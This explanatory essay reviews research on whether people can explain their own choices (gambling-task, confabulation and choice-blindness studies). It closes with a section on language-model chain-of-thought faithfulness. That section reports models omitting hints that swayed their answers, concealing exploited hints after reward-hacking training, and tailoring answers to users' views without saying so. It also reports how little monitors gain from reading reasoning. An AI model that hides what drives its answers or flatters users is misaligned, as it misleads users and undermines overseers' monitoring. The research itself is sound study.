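Wang and colleagues designed a version of the game to test whether players bet low out of caution. In two experiments with a total of 36 students, players chose cards from four decks and bet $25 or $50 on each card. When a player had taken six to eight cards in a row from a good deck, they saw a message that the game had restarted, and the payoffs moved to different decks. Each player had to find the good decks many times instead of once. Players knew what kinds of decks there were, but not which was which.

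The same students also bet on decks in a separate task, where the screen showed how likely each deck was to be good. This measured how cautious they were when they knew the odds. For the card game, Wang and colleagues then calculated how likely the chosen deck was to be good given the results so far, and predicted how often the player would bet high if they were as cautious as in the separate task.

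In the simpler version of the game, one of the four decks was good. The payoffs imply that the good deck won on 80% of its cards and each bad deck on 30%. Before anyone takes a card, each deck has a 25% chance of being the good one. If a player takes two cards from the same deck and both win, Bayes' rule gives the probability that it is the good deck:

(0.25 × 0.8²) ÷ (0.25 × 0.8² + 0.75 × 0.3²) = 0.70

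Players in the first experiment bet high every time when the screen showed a 70% chance, but less than 65% of the time when they had to learn from the cards and the calculated chance was 70%. With some exceptions, players in both experiments bet high less often than their risk aversion predicted. Wang and colleagues concluded that risk aversion explains only part of the delay in betting high.

The calculation also shows why even a fully aware player's choices should improve before her bets do. After a single win, the chance that the winning deck is good is 47%, compared with about 18% for each of the others. That is a good reason to choose the deck again, but not much of a reason to bet more on it. Wang and colleagues' predictions account for this, but a simple comparison of when choices and bets improve does not.

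Their predictions do assume that players remember every result and combine them perfectly. A student who had forgotten one of the wins, or who underestimated how much evidence two wins provide, might think the chance was only 50% and bet low. Her bet would then reflect what she believed, so there would be no hidden knowledge to explain. Players were also less sensitive to changes in the odds when they had to learn the odds from the cards, as one would expect if their estimates were imprecise.

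Wang and colleagues suggest instead that players in the card game rely on a feeling of risk, which may be unconscious and may even be a somatic marker. Students who were cautious when the screen showed the odds were not especially cautious in the card game, although their caution was fairly consistent between the simple and complex versions of each task. But Wang and colleagues did not measure what players believed about the odds or how their bodies reacted, so they cannot distinguish such a feeling from ordinary uncertainty.

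### Whether the questions create the knowledge

Persaud's comparison of the two kinds of questions raises the possibility that the questionnaire made players aware of something they would not otherwise have noticed. Scientific American argued that it did, because examining what they knew made players more aware of it. If so, the questionnaire itself produced some of the conscious knowledge that Maia and McClelland found.

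There is little evidence that the type of question affected players' choices. In Maia and McClelland's experiment, players who answered the questionnaire took about 64 of their 100 cards from the good decks, compared with 59 for those who answered the open questions. The difference was not statistically significant, but the data were compatible with the questionnaire group taking anywhere from four fewer good cards to 14 more. Fernie and Tunney also found no significant difference, and they report that the type of question did not affect when Persaud's players began to prefer the good decks.

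Answering the questionnaire made Maia and McClelland's players more likely to draw their next card from one of the best decks, perhaps because they had just named that deck. The effect did not seem to last beyond that card.

The questions did not measurably improve players' choices, as they should have if they made players more aware and that awareness guided their choices. Perhaps the questions only revealed knowledge players already had, or created awareness players did not need in order to choose well. Neither possibility alone explains why the questionnaire changed the bets. Fernie and Tunney suggest that detailed questions may have made players more certain, and so less afraid to bet, without making them stop exploring other decks.

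Maia and McClelland's timing does not settle when players come to know which decks are good, because repeated questioning may have influenced the players. Most could already identify one of the best decks when first questioned, after 20 cards, and no earlier questions could have influenced them. But the best decks at that stage were often the $100 ones. By card 50, when at least 80% knew that the $50 decks were good, they had already answered the same questions three times. An experimenter could avoid this problem by questioning each player only once, at different points in the game for different players.

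### Having the knowledge and using it

Maia and McClelland accept that even if players had conscious knowledge before anyone asked, they may not have used it to choose. They do not assume that players keep a running estimate of each deck's average. Players may work one out only when asked, by recalling some of the cards they have seen. The same memories could also influence their choices directly, without any conscious step. Another possibility, favored by the Iowa group, is that choices and conscious knowledge come from partly separate processes. In all of these cases, players would choose well and be able to say which decks are good.

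Maia and McClelland proposed giving players a second task that occupies their working memory. If players rely on unconscious knowledge to choose well, the second task should have little effect on their choices. Fernie and Tunney cite three studies in which extra demands on working memory made people play worse. In *Disadvantageous Deck Selection in the Iowa Gambling Task*, Hawthorne and Pierce had some people monitor numbers while they played. They were less aware of the size of their wins and losses than people who could give the game their full attention.

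These results favour the view that players need conscious knowledge, but a distracted player may also fail to take in what a card has cost her. She would then have less to learn from, whether consciously or unconsciously.

People with amnesia provide another test. According to Fernie and Tunney, Gutbrod and colleagues found in 2006 that patients with amnesia neither learned to choose well nor gained knowledge of the decks. But players in that experiment had to wait between choosing a card and seeing the result, which may have made the game especially hard for the patients. In the same year, Turnbull and Evans found that when the delays were not so long, people with amnesia could learn to choose well. This suggests that players can learn to choose well without a lasting conscious memory of the decks. The finding does not rule out a role for short-lived conscious memory, since a patient may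 still remember the last few cards when choosing the next.

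## How people explain their own choices

A person's explanation of why they made a decision, called a self-explanation, can be wrong even when they know all the relevant facts. For example, a player in the gambling task may know that deck B loses money and still be wrong about why they avoided it on a particular turn. Psychologists call a self-explanation a confabulation if the person gives it sincerely but has made it up from what seems plausible, without access to the real cause.

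Much of the evidence for confabulation comes from Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 review, which included the detergent and stocking studies. They discovered the effect of position by accident, when they tried and failed to influence shoppers with the smell of the clothes. It appeared when 52 passers-by judged the four identical pairs of stockings and when 378 others judged four different nightgowns. Nobody who explained their choice mentioned where the item lay. When the interviewer suggested that position might have mattered, people usually gave a worried glance, as if they thought they had misunderstood the question or were talking to a lunatic.

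In another of their experiments, students watched an interview with a college teacher who had a European accent. He was warm in one version and cold in the other, but his looks, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same. Most students who saw the warm version found these traits attractive, and most who saw the cold version found them irritating. Yet the students denied that their liking for the teacher had affected how they rated his traits. Those who saw the cold version said the traits had made them dislike him.

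Nisbett and Wilson concluded that these students had cause and effect backwards. Only the teacher's manner differed between the versions, so the students were wrong to deny that their liking for the teacher affected their opinion of the accent. But the experiment doesn't rule out the influence they did report, because a student who found the accent irritating may well have liked the teacher less as a result.

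People also credit factors that made no detectable difference. Nisbett and Wilson had 152 students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. Students found the extract about equally moving with or without it, but 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the emotional impact. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that these students may have been guessing what the experimenter wanted to hear.

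These experiments do not show how often people are wrong in everyday life, because Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. But their own predictions about what would influence participants were no more accurate than the participants' reports. Most of the factors the researchers expected to matter had no effect, and many that they expected to be irrelevant did matter.

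### Outsiders give the same answers

If people can observe what caused their choices, they should explain those choices better than someone who only knows the situation. Researchers test this with an observer control. They ask outsiders to guess what influenced the participants and compare those guesses with the participants' own reports.

Nisbett and Wilson describe an early example from Bibb Latané and John Darley, who found that people are less likely to help someone in distress when others are present. Participants insisted that the other people had not influenced them, no matter how the experimenters phrased the question. People who only heard a description of the experiments also said that the presence of others would make no difference.

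The word-pair study gave a similar result. Outsiders judged how likely each pair, such as "ocean" and "moon", was to bring its target word, in this case "Tide", to mind. Their judgments correlated positively with the influence that participants had reported. Both the judgments and the reports correlated slightly negatively with the pairs' actual influence.

Agreement of this kind is more informative when both groups are wrong, because two people who give the right answer may have reached it in different ways. If they make the same mistake, and one of them has no access to the other's thoughts, they probably drew their answers from the same source.

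Nisbett and Nancy Bellows designed an experiment in which they expected people to be accurate about some influences and inaccurate about others. Women read a long application for a job as a counsellor at a crisis centre. Different versions included or left out each of five details, which were that the applicant was attractive, that she had excellent grades, that she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, that she had been in a serious car accident, and that the reader was going to meet her. The women rated the applicant on four qualities, then said how each detail had affected each rating. Outsiders who had not read an application answered general questions, such as how much they would like someone if they knew she was attractive.

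| Rating | Correlation between participants' reports and outsiders' guesses | Correlation between participants' reports and actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The participants were accurate about what affected their ratings of intelligence, where everyone knows good grades are supposed to count. The outsiders were just as accurate, with a correlation of 0.98 between their guesses and the actual effects. Neither group was accurate about the other three ratings.

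Nisbett and Wilson argue that both groups relied on shared theories about what usually causes what. People learn some of these theories as explicit rules ("I stopped because the light changed") and absorb others from their culture or from experience. Sometimes they judge that something is a cause because it resembles the effect. Someone who wants to know why they enjoyed a party may ask why people enjoy parties, conclude that they liked the other guests, and check only that none of their worst enemies was there. This may feel like introspection. The answer will be right when the theory fits the case, so a correct answer is not evidence of inner access to the cause. Nisbett and Wilson therefore propose that a report counts as awareness of a cause only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

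This is a good standard, but the job application experiment is weaker evidence than its correlations suggest. Each correlation is based on only five data points, one for each detail. By the usual formula, a correlation of 0.14 is then compatible with any true value from about −0.85 to 0.91. The intelligence result has a different problem. Outsiders were almost perfectly accurate, so participants had almost no room to do better.

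The comparison also used group averages. Each woman read only one version, so nobody could know how much the coffee had affected her in particular. If the women whom the coffee influenced most also reported the most influence, they would have known something about themselves that no outsider could guess, and the averages would not have shown it. Critics who reanalysed the data objected to the statistical tests and found clear evidence that participants had some access to the causes of their ratings.

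### Causes, feelings and thoughts

Nisbett and Wilson's argument applies only to what people say about causes. They accept that people know with near certainty what they are sensing and attending to, and know their own emotions, opinions and plans better than an observer does. A shopper can know that she prefers the pair on the right and that she was trying to judge quality, and still be wrong about what produced the preference.

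People can also report thoughts that occurred on the way to an answer, and they easily mistake these thoughts for the process that produced it. Nisbett and Wilson asked an acquaintance how he had remembered his mother's maiden name. He replied that he had first thought of his uncle's surname, which was the same. That was probably true, but it did not explain how the uncle's name had come to mind.

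*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical reply, argues that sceptics have misread the stocking study because they mistake the causes of a mental process for the process itself, and reasoning or looking back for introspection. On this argument, a shopper might know by introspection that she is comparing the stockings and finds the last pair smoother, but introspection was never supposed to reveal that the order of the stockings had influenced the comparison. To identify that influence, she has to reason about causes, and the interviewer asks her to do so after she has chosen.

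This argument defends introspection but gives little support to people's explanations of their own choices. The interviewers wanted to know why people chose one pair. If introspection cannot identify the causes of a decision, anyone who wants to know them needs another source, however accurate the person's introspection is.

### Explaining an act someone else started

In the stocking study, the experimenters could show that position influenced shoppers' choices overall, but not that it had influenced any particular shopper. Split-brain patients provide clearer individual cases. Surgeons have cut the main connection between the two halves of these patients' brains to treat severe epilepsy. For most people, speech depends mainly on the left hemisphere. In *Introspection is an illusion created by the brain*, Chater points out that if only the right hemisphere has the information needed for a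 task, the left hemisphere has no access to the reason the patient acted as they did.

Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux reported the best-known case in the 1970s. They showed a patient two pictures at once, a chicken's claw to his left hemisphere and a snowy scene to his right. He then pointed to related pictures, choosing a chicken with his right hand, which the left hemisphere controls, and a shovel with his left. When they asked why, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

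The hemisphere that was speaking had never received the picture of the snow, so the patient had neither forgotten it nor kept quiet about it. That hemisphere had information only about the claw and the hand's choice, and the patient made up a reason from these, apparently without noticing that he was guessing. The case shows that a person can fluently explain an act with no access to its cause. It is weaker evidence about everyone else, whose hemispheres constantly exchange information.

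### Explaining a choice one did not make

In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) complain that psychologists constantly cite Nisbett and Wilson but have not continued their research. The group, at Lund University in Sweden, had devised a way to continue it with healthy people.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive. Each person saw 15 pairs. After some choices, the experimenter slid the chosen photograph across the table and asked the person to look at it and explain the choice. On three of the 15 trials, he used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected.

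People noticed the switch at the time on only 46 of 354 trials, or 13%. Even those who had unlimited time and saw the less similar pairs noticed no more than 27%. Including switches that people claimed only in the later interview to have noticed raised the total to at most 26%. People who had caught one switch watched for more, so counting only the trials up to each person's first detection gave an even lower rate. The researchers call this failure to notice choice blindness.

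Most people explained the choice they had not made. Some reasons fitted only the photo they were holding. For example, someone who had picked a blonde woman might say they chose the woman in the photo for her dark hair. Other reasons fitted only the face they had originally picked, as when someone holding a photo of an unsmiling woman praised her smile. Many reasons were too general to assign to either face.

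Three raters who did not know which trials involved a switch compared these explanations with the ones people gave for their real choices and found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty. The explanations were also similar in length, and people were no more likely to be unable to answer. People questioned their own motives more often after a switch, but only in 5% of the explanations.

Petter Johansson told the BPS Research Digest that interviews afterwards had ruled out the possibility that people noticed the switch but were too polite to say so. A later experiment by Johansson, Hall and Sikstrom with faces and abstract patterns also counts against this explanation, because people often remembered the switched picture as the one they had chosen. *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, which applies the method to investments and pensions, reports that many people in earlier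 experiments missed such switches even when researchers allowed for attention, engagement and social pressure.

A person who chose a blonde woman and then explains the choice by praising the dark hair of the woman they rejected cannot be reporting why they chose. This evidence is stronger than the evidence from the stockings because it shows that a particular person's explanation was wrong on a particular occasion. Johansson and colleagues also raise the more radical possibility that people's explanations for their real choices are no more accurate. If people had access to their reasons on ordinary trials and lost it after a switch, their explanations should have sounded different in the two cases.

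Secretly switching the photographs shows where people get their explanations when someone has tampered with the evidence, but not how accurate those explanations are when nobody has. People who have just chosen a face have good reason to trust that the experimenter has given them the right photograph. When he asks why they chose it, they may simply look at it and describe what they like. They could do the same when the photograph is the one they chose, and often be right, because the features that appeal to them now probably also appealed to them a few seconds ago.

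Chater goes much further and takes choice blindness as evidence that people have no stable beliefs or desires to look inward at, and that the mind improvises them whenever someone asks. Forgetting which of two strangers' faces one preferred is poor evidence for this. It was a trivial choice between people the participants would never meet, and a person can have lasting preferences without remembering every time they acted on them.

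### Thinking aloud

The studies above all asked for explanations after the event. In the 1980s, Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that researchers would get better evidence if people thought aloud during a task. Someone multiplying 17 by 6 might say, "Ten sixes are sixty, seven sixes are forty-two, a hundred and two." They are voicing what is already on their mind and need no theory of how their mind works. The researcher works out the method from what they say. If the researcher instead asks afterwards why they did it that way, the person has to remember their thoughts and then interpret them, and can go wrong at either step. One comparison of methods found substantial forgetting or fabrication in after-the-event reports on every task.

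Asking people for reasons can change the thinking that the reasons are supposed to describe. Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best found evidence of this in a 2011 meta-analysis of 94 comparisons between people who spoke during a task and people who worked in silence, with nearly 3,500 participants. People asked to describe or explain their thoughts did better than those who worked in silence, whereas thinking aloud made almost no difference to how well people did (a correlation of −0.03).

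Ericsson had argued for the method since the 1980s and so had a stake in the result, but the finding about explanations suggests that the analysis could detect an effect. A more serious limit is that unchanged performance does not prove unchanged thinking, a point McLaren and colleagues raised about questions during a task. Nor does it prove that people say everything relevant. A shopper who thought aloud at the table of stockings would probably have mentioned the knit and the sheerness. If the stockings' position influenced her without entering her thoughts, she could not have mentioned it.

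### Reporting how much each factor mattered

Many everyday choices involve weighing several features, such as the size of a home against its kitchen. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, tested whether people know how much weight they give to each feature. Each of their studies had about 300 American participants. Researchers have since adapted the method for language models.

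Each person made 100 choices between two homes to rent, which a table described on nine attributes. They then reported how much each attribute had counted and how they had combined them. With so many choices from one person, the researchers could estimate that person's actual weights, which Nisbett and Bellows could not do from a single application. The standard model adds up the attributes like this:

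value of a home = *w*₁ × *a*₁ + *w*₂ × *a*₂ + … + *w*₉ × *a*₉

Here *a* is the home's score on an attribute, from 0 to 1, and *w* is the weight the person gives it. Suppose someone gives size a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen 0.20, and ignores everything else. Home A scores 0.8 for size and 0.3 for its kitchen, so its value is 0.66. Home B scores 0.5 and 0.9, so its value is about 0.56. The person picks A, but someone who weighted the two attributes equally would pick B. Researchers can use differences like this over 100 choices to work out which weights a person is using.

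People also take shortcuts. They may base their decision on one attribute, give equal weight to every attribute they consider, or note which home is better on each attribute and ignore by how much. Earlier researchers had assumed that everyone used the full calculation. Morris and colleagues found that only 40% did, so the earlier studies had probably misjudged how much people knew.

The weights people reported matched the estimated ones closely. The correlation for each person averaged 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in another, and 0.57 in a study where people chose between real films and then had to watch a trailer for one they had picked. About half of those choosing homes had used only one attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations were almost as high when people who used only one attribute were excluded (0.75, 0.82 and 0.52). People were less accurate about their method.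 Between 35% and 47% correctly reported which shortcuts they had used, compared with the 17% expected from guessing.

Morris and colleagues then added a stricter observer control than Nisbett and Bellows had used. Each observer saw all of one person's choices and earned more money for estimating that person's weights more accurately. The people who had made the choices were not paid for accuracy but still did better. Their average correlations were 0.17 higher for homes and 0.25 higher for films, so the observers averaged about 0.63 and 0.32.

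These people evidently knew something that the observers could not get from the choices or from general theories. They may have been directly aware of how they were choosing, or they may have known facts about themselves, such as that they had always hated small homes. Morris and colleagues think such knowledge of facts is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers who resembled the person demographically did no better. They accept that neither finding rules it out.

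People may also have remembered a plan. The experimenters had told them at the start to pay attention to how they chose, and someone who decides to go by size can report this later. Nisbett and Wilson allowed for such cases, writing that people know their intentions and what they attended to, and so may explain some actions better than an observer can. The new results contradict their broader claim that self-reports are generally no more accurate than outsiders' predictions, but not their claim that people miss influences they never thought about. Morris and colleagues asked only about attributes in the table. They suggest testing whether people can also report the effect of a subtle visual cue. Accurate reports of that effect would be much harder to explain by a remembered plan.

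The researchers described the task to 147 decision scientists, whose average prediction for the correlation was 0.44, about half the real figure for homes. Senior faculty members predicted only 0.32. The scientists' predictions about shortcuts, however, were accurate.

A student thesis by Farber (2026) seems to show the opposite. Farber had 471 people each make 27 choices between foods that varied on nine attributes, then rank the attributes by importance. Only 12.9% ranked first the attribute that seemed to have mattered most in their choices, compared with about 11% expected from random guessing. People may have less insight into how they choose food, but some of the mismatch may come from errors in estimating which attribute mattered most. An estimate based on 27 choices is unreliable with nine attributes, and Morris and colleagues used 100 choices because their simulations showed that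 they needed a large number.

### When people explain themselves accurately

Nisbett and Wilson expected people to be right about the cause of their behavior when it is noticeable and plausible, and when few other plausible causes could mislead them. If a stranger hits someone and walks off, the victim will have no trouble explaining why they dislike the stranger. People can also explain decisions that follow rules they have learned. Clinical psychologists and stockbrokers can say, with some accuracy, how much weight they give to different test scores or financial indicators, though a 1971 review also found serious errors in every study that compared the stated weights with the actual ones. Nisbett and Wilson suspected that the experts were reciting their training. They suggested asking a stockbroker how a colleague weighs the same indicators, to see whether the answer predicts the stockbroker's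 own decisions as well as the stockbroker's self-report does.

Small changes in the situation can remove this accuracy. In one type of experiment, people say words or sentences and the experimenter responds with "good" or "uh-huh" to a particular kind, such as plural nouns. People begin to say more of that kind and, when questioned carefully, can usually explain why, since little else is happening and praise is an obvious reason to repeat something. In a disguised version, participants believed that they were the experimenter and that the person praising them was the subject. Even under extensive questioning, none of them reported the connection between the praise and what they said.

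People are likely to overlook causes that do not seem like reasons, such as the order in which they saw the options or what they had just compared them with. They may also overlook the effect of something that did not happen. For example, someone may dislike a colleague for never saying hello, but blame something the colleague did. A small cause is easy to miss when the effect is large. Nisbett and Wilson report that insomniacs blamed stress or anxiety for their sleeplessness and overlooked overheated rooms and irregular hours. Such beliefs are hard to correct because an insomniac can nearly always find something stressful to blame.

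People explain their choices less accurately after a delay. Soon after a choice, they can at least remember what was in front of them. Later they may forget the real cause or remember one that was not there, so Nisbett and Wilson expect their explanations to become more stereotyped. People whose choices reflect a social bias may also not want to know about it, or may know and not want to say so, as Morris and colleagues point out.

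Their own participants had unusually good conditions for explaining their choices, since they made the same kind of choice 100 times, with every attribute labelled, and reported on it straight afterwards. Even so, individual accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. None of the factors the researchers measured, including reasoning ability, attention and how insightful people considered themselves, reliably predicted who would be accurate. Sounding confident is no better a guide, since the people who explained choices they had never made sounded as certain as they did about their real ones.

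## What a language model's written reasoning leaves out

A language model can write out a chain of thought before it answers, much as a person thinks aloud. The text may still leave out what led the model to its answer.

The chain of thought is sometimes part of the calculation, like the intermediate figures someone writes down during a long sum, and sometimes a justification for an answer the model would have given anyway. It can also be both, as when a model needs the text to work through a problem but something in the question has already biased it toward one answer.

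### When the answer depends on the text

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why some calculations have to go through the text. Nearly all leading models are transformers, which pass their input through a fixed series of layers in one direction. A result from a late layer can get back to an early one only if the model writes it down, so that it enters the first layer as part of the input. A transformer can do a short calculation, such as a simple addition, within its layers, and may then describe a different method from the one it used. But a long enough series of steps, each needing the result of the last, has to pass through the text.

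Researchers can check whether an answer depended on a model's written reasoning by changing that reasoning. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this with eight sets of multiple-choice questions in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. In one question, 30% of a population own a television, 24% of those owners have at least four, and the model must work out what share of the population has at least four. The model multiplied the two figures and chose 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in its reasoning and let it continue, it worked out 6% but chose 4.67%.

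They also cut the reasoning off after each sentence and made the model answer at once. On algebra problems like this one, the model's answer with full reasoning differed from its answer with none more than 60% of the time. On three sets of school science questions, the two answers differed less than 10% of the time. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots did not improve accuracy, which suggests that the model was not just benefiting from extra time to calculate. On most tasks, larger models depended on the written reasoning less than smaller ones did.

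These tests show whether the written reasoning affects the answer, but not whether that reasoning is complete. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that an answer can depend on unfaithful reasoning, and that reasoning produced after the answer is settled can still be faithful.

More recent models show a similar difference between easy and hard questions. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, two models trained to reason at length before answering. The researchers interrupted the model at many points in its reasoning and made it answer immediately. They also trained a probe, a small program that predicts the final answer from the model's activations. They then gave the text so far to another language model and asked whether the reasoning had reached an answer yet.

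On general-knowledge questions, the probe and the forced answers usually matched the final answer from early in the reasoning, long before a reader of the text could tell what it would be. On graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek-R1's probe and the reader started near chance and improved at almost the same rate. The difference between the two kinds of question was smaller for GPT-OSS. Stopping the reasoning as soon as the probe was confident shortened the text by up to 80% on the easier questions and 30% on the harder ones, with similar accuracy.

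A model that already favours an answer can still use the surplus text, which Boppana and colleagues call "performative", to check that answer. They found that passages in which the model backtracks or has a sudden realisation appear almost only in responses where the probe also registers a large change in confidence, so these passages seem to reflect real changes in the calculation. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) gives a reason to expect some surplus text anyway. Working out an answer from scratch wastes effort when it is already likely to be right, so a confident model has little use for further reasoning and may discount any that points to a different answer.

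Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found the same kind of early commitment in models choosing whether to use an external tool. A probe could sometimes predict the choice before the model had written any reasoning. The researchers then altered the model's activations to reverse the choice, which succeeded in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test. The chain of thought often justified the new choice. Like the split-brain patient with the shovel, the model produced reasons for a choice that the experimenters had brought about. But the altered activations may also have shaped the reasoning, which may then have helped to produce the choice.

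### The hint experiment

Researchers can test whether a chain of thought leaves out a particular influence by adding that influence themselves. Turpin and colleagues did this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Turpin and colleagues added features to their questions that favoured a particular answer, such as a suggestion from a supposed expert. These features changed the models' answers, but the reasoning did not mention them.

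Later researchers turned this into a standard procedure:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask the question again with a hint that points to a different answer.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Count how many of those chains of thought mention the hint.

Suppose a model answers 200 four-option questions, first without a hint and then with one. With the hint, it gives the same answer on 140 questions, switches to the hinted answer on 48, and switches to one of the other two options on 12. The mention rate is calculated only from the 48 switches to the hinted answer. If the hint is mentioned in the reasoning for 18 of those, the rate is 18 ÷ 48, or 37.5%.

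The 12 other switches suggest that the model sometimes changes its answer for reasons unrelated to the hint. They are spread over two options, about six each, so about six of the 48 switches would probably have happened without the hint. A chain of thought need not mention a hint that had no effect, so those six should not count as omissions. If none of them mentioned the hint, the rate among the answers that the hint changed is 18 ÷ 42, or 43%.

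Unlike most experiments on people, this design gives evidence about individual answers, because a researcher can ask the same model the same question with and without the hint.

Checking whether a model mentions a hint in its chain of thought is an imperfect test of what it can report, because the researcher asks the model to solve a problem, not to list what influenced it. If the model leaves out a hint that influenced its answer, the chain of thought is incomplete, but the model might still have named the hint if asked.

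### How often the reasoning mentions the hint

The best-known results come from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025), which used six kinds of hint. Young reports that the chain of thought mentioned the hint 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Chains of thought that left the hint out tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so lack of space does not seem to explain the omissions.

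Chen and colleagues also found that further training that rewarded correct answers made models mention the hints slightly more often, but the gains then levelled off. When training instead taught models to exploit hints for reward, the models mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time. The reward depended only on the answer, so nothing in that training favoured mentioning the hint.

Training aimed at the reasoning itself may work better. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) reports an experiment with 800 training questions and a small model, GPT-OSS 20B. A monitor that read the model's reasoning on questions with hints scored 0.47 before the training and 0.82 afterwards. This was a single run, so it doesn't show how much the result would vary.

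Young repeated the hint experiment on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The models answered 498 questions and switched answers 10,276 times in response to the five kinds of hint that consisted of added text. The overall mention rate was 69.7%, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Size did not explain the differences. Two models with 32 billion parameters (the numbers set during training) had rates of 56.3% and 81.0%.

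Young used two methods to decide whether the reasoning had mentioned a hint. In one, a language model judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint. In the other, a program searched for telltale words such as "professor", and three language models judged only the cases where the program found none.

| What the hint tells the model | Rate according to the single judge | Rate with the word search first |
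|---|---|---|
| It gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question list this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grading system expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer from the key without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Young concludes from the single judge's figures that models least often acknowledge hints that apply social pressure, such as the professor's opinion. But when the word search is run first, the professor's hint has the highest acknowledgment rate. Perhaps the reasoning often mentions the professor but gives other grounds for the answer. Whether that counts as an omission, and therefore how the hints rank, depends on what one wants to know.

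Comparisons between experiments have the same problem. Young found a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, almost twice Chen and colleagues' figure for a model of the same name. Young suggests the rate was higher because the new hints were more explicit, the judges used a broader definition, and the model may have changed since the earlier experiment. The higher rates are therefore not good evidence that models' reasoning became more faithful between 2025 and 2026.

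Whether a model acknowledges a hint may also depend on what the hint suggests about the situation. Young cites an experiment in which Cornish and Rogers gave 445 logic puzzles to DeepSeek-R1. In its reasoning, the model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A user who saw it acknowledge the harmful hints could easily assume that it acknowledged every hint.

Many users see only the final answer, not the chain of thought. Using a rough keyword count, Young found the hints mentioned in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS 120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young says the models suppress the information, but this goes beyond the evidence, because final answers are usually shorter and the question did not ask about influences. Still, someone who reads only the final answer will miss most of the hints that the reasoning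 mentions.

### Newer models and less obvious hints

In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6. Their hints indicated what the user would like to hear, rather than the answers to exam questions. In one scenario, the model answers a question about a county board's vote on resettling refugees, and the conversation includes signs that the user is either liberal or conservative.

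The researchers put this information either in the user's message or in the output of a tool, such as one that retrieves documents. They also varied its form, giving the model either a direct summary of the user's preference or raw material, such as emails, from which it had to infer the preference. They counted a chain of thought only if it stated a decision to tailor the answer to the user, not if it just mentioned the preference.

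Gema and colleagues calculated how often a model followed the preference without stating this decision:

unstated following = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those whose reasoning states the decision)

For example, if half of a model's answers follow the preference and the reasoning states the decision in 40% of those, then 30% of all its answers (0.5 × 0.6) follow the preference without the decision being stated in the reasoning.

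All 15 models stated the decision less often when they had to infer the preference, and less often when the information came from a tool than when it came from the user's message. The difference between the two sources ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source did not solve the problem. With this instruction, the gap between the two sources in how often models followed the preference without saying so shrank for seven models and grew for four. For some of the seven, it shrank mainly because the models left out more when the information was in the user's message.

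These results are harder to interpret than those of the exam experiments. Between 43% and 58% of the answers sided with the user, depending on the condition, and some might have done so anyway. Gema and colleagues reduced this risk by counting only scenarios in which the same model had not taken a firm position without the information. But a model that hedges once may take a side the next time for unrelated reasons.

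They also tested whether the reasoning helps a monitor, which is another language model, detect when an answer follows the user's preference. They measured the chance that the monitor would score an answer that did so higher than one that did not, where guessing would give 0.5. This chance was between 0.71 and 0.73 when the monitor saw both the answer and the reasoning. The reasoning added only 0.01 to 0.02 over the answer alone when the information came from the user, and no detectable amount when it came from a tool. A weaker monitor gained slightly more from the reasoning but performed worse overall.

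### Contradictory answers without any hint

In all of these experiments, researchers introduced the influences themselves. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for omissions in models' reasoning about ordinary questions. They wrote 4,834 pairs of yes-or-no questions in which the second reverses the first, such as whether film A came out later than film B and whether film B came out later than film A. A consistent model must answer yes to one and no to the other.

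Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash gave inconsistent answers when researchers asked it about the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, it said no in 198 of 200 attempts, often reasoning correctly that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern. Asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it should have said yes, but it said no in 126 of 200 attempts. In one of these, it argued that comparing places on different continents in this way was not meaningful. That argument may look reasonable on its own, but it conflicts with the model's reasoning on the first question, which made exactly that kind of comparison.

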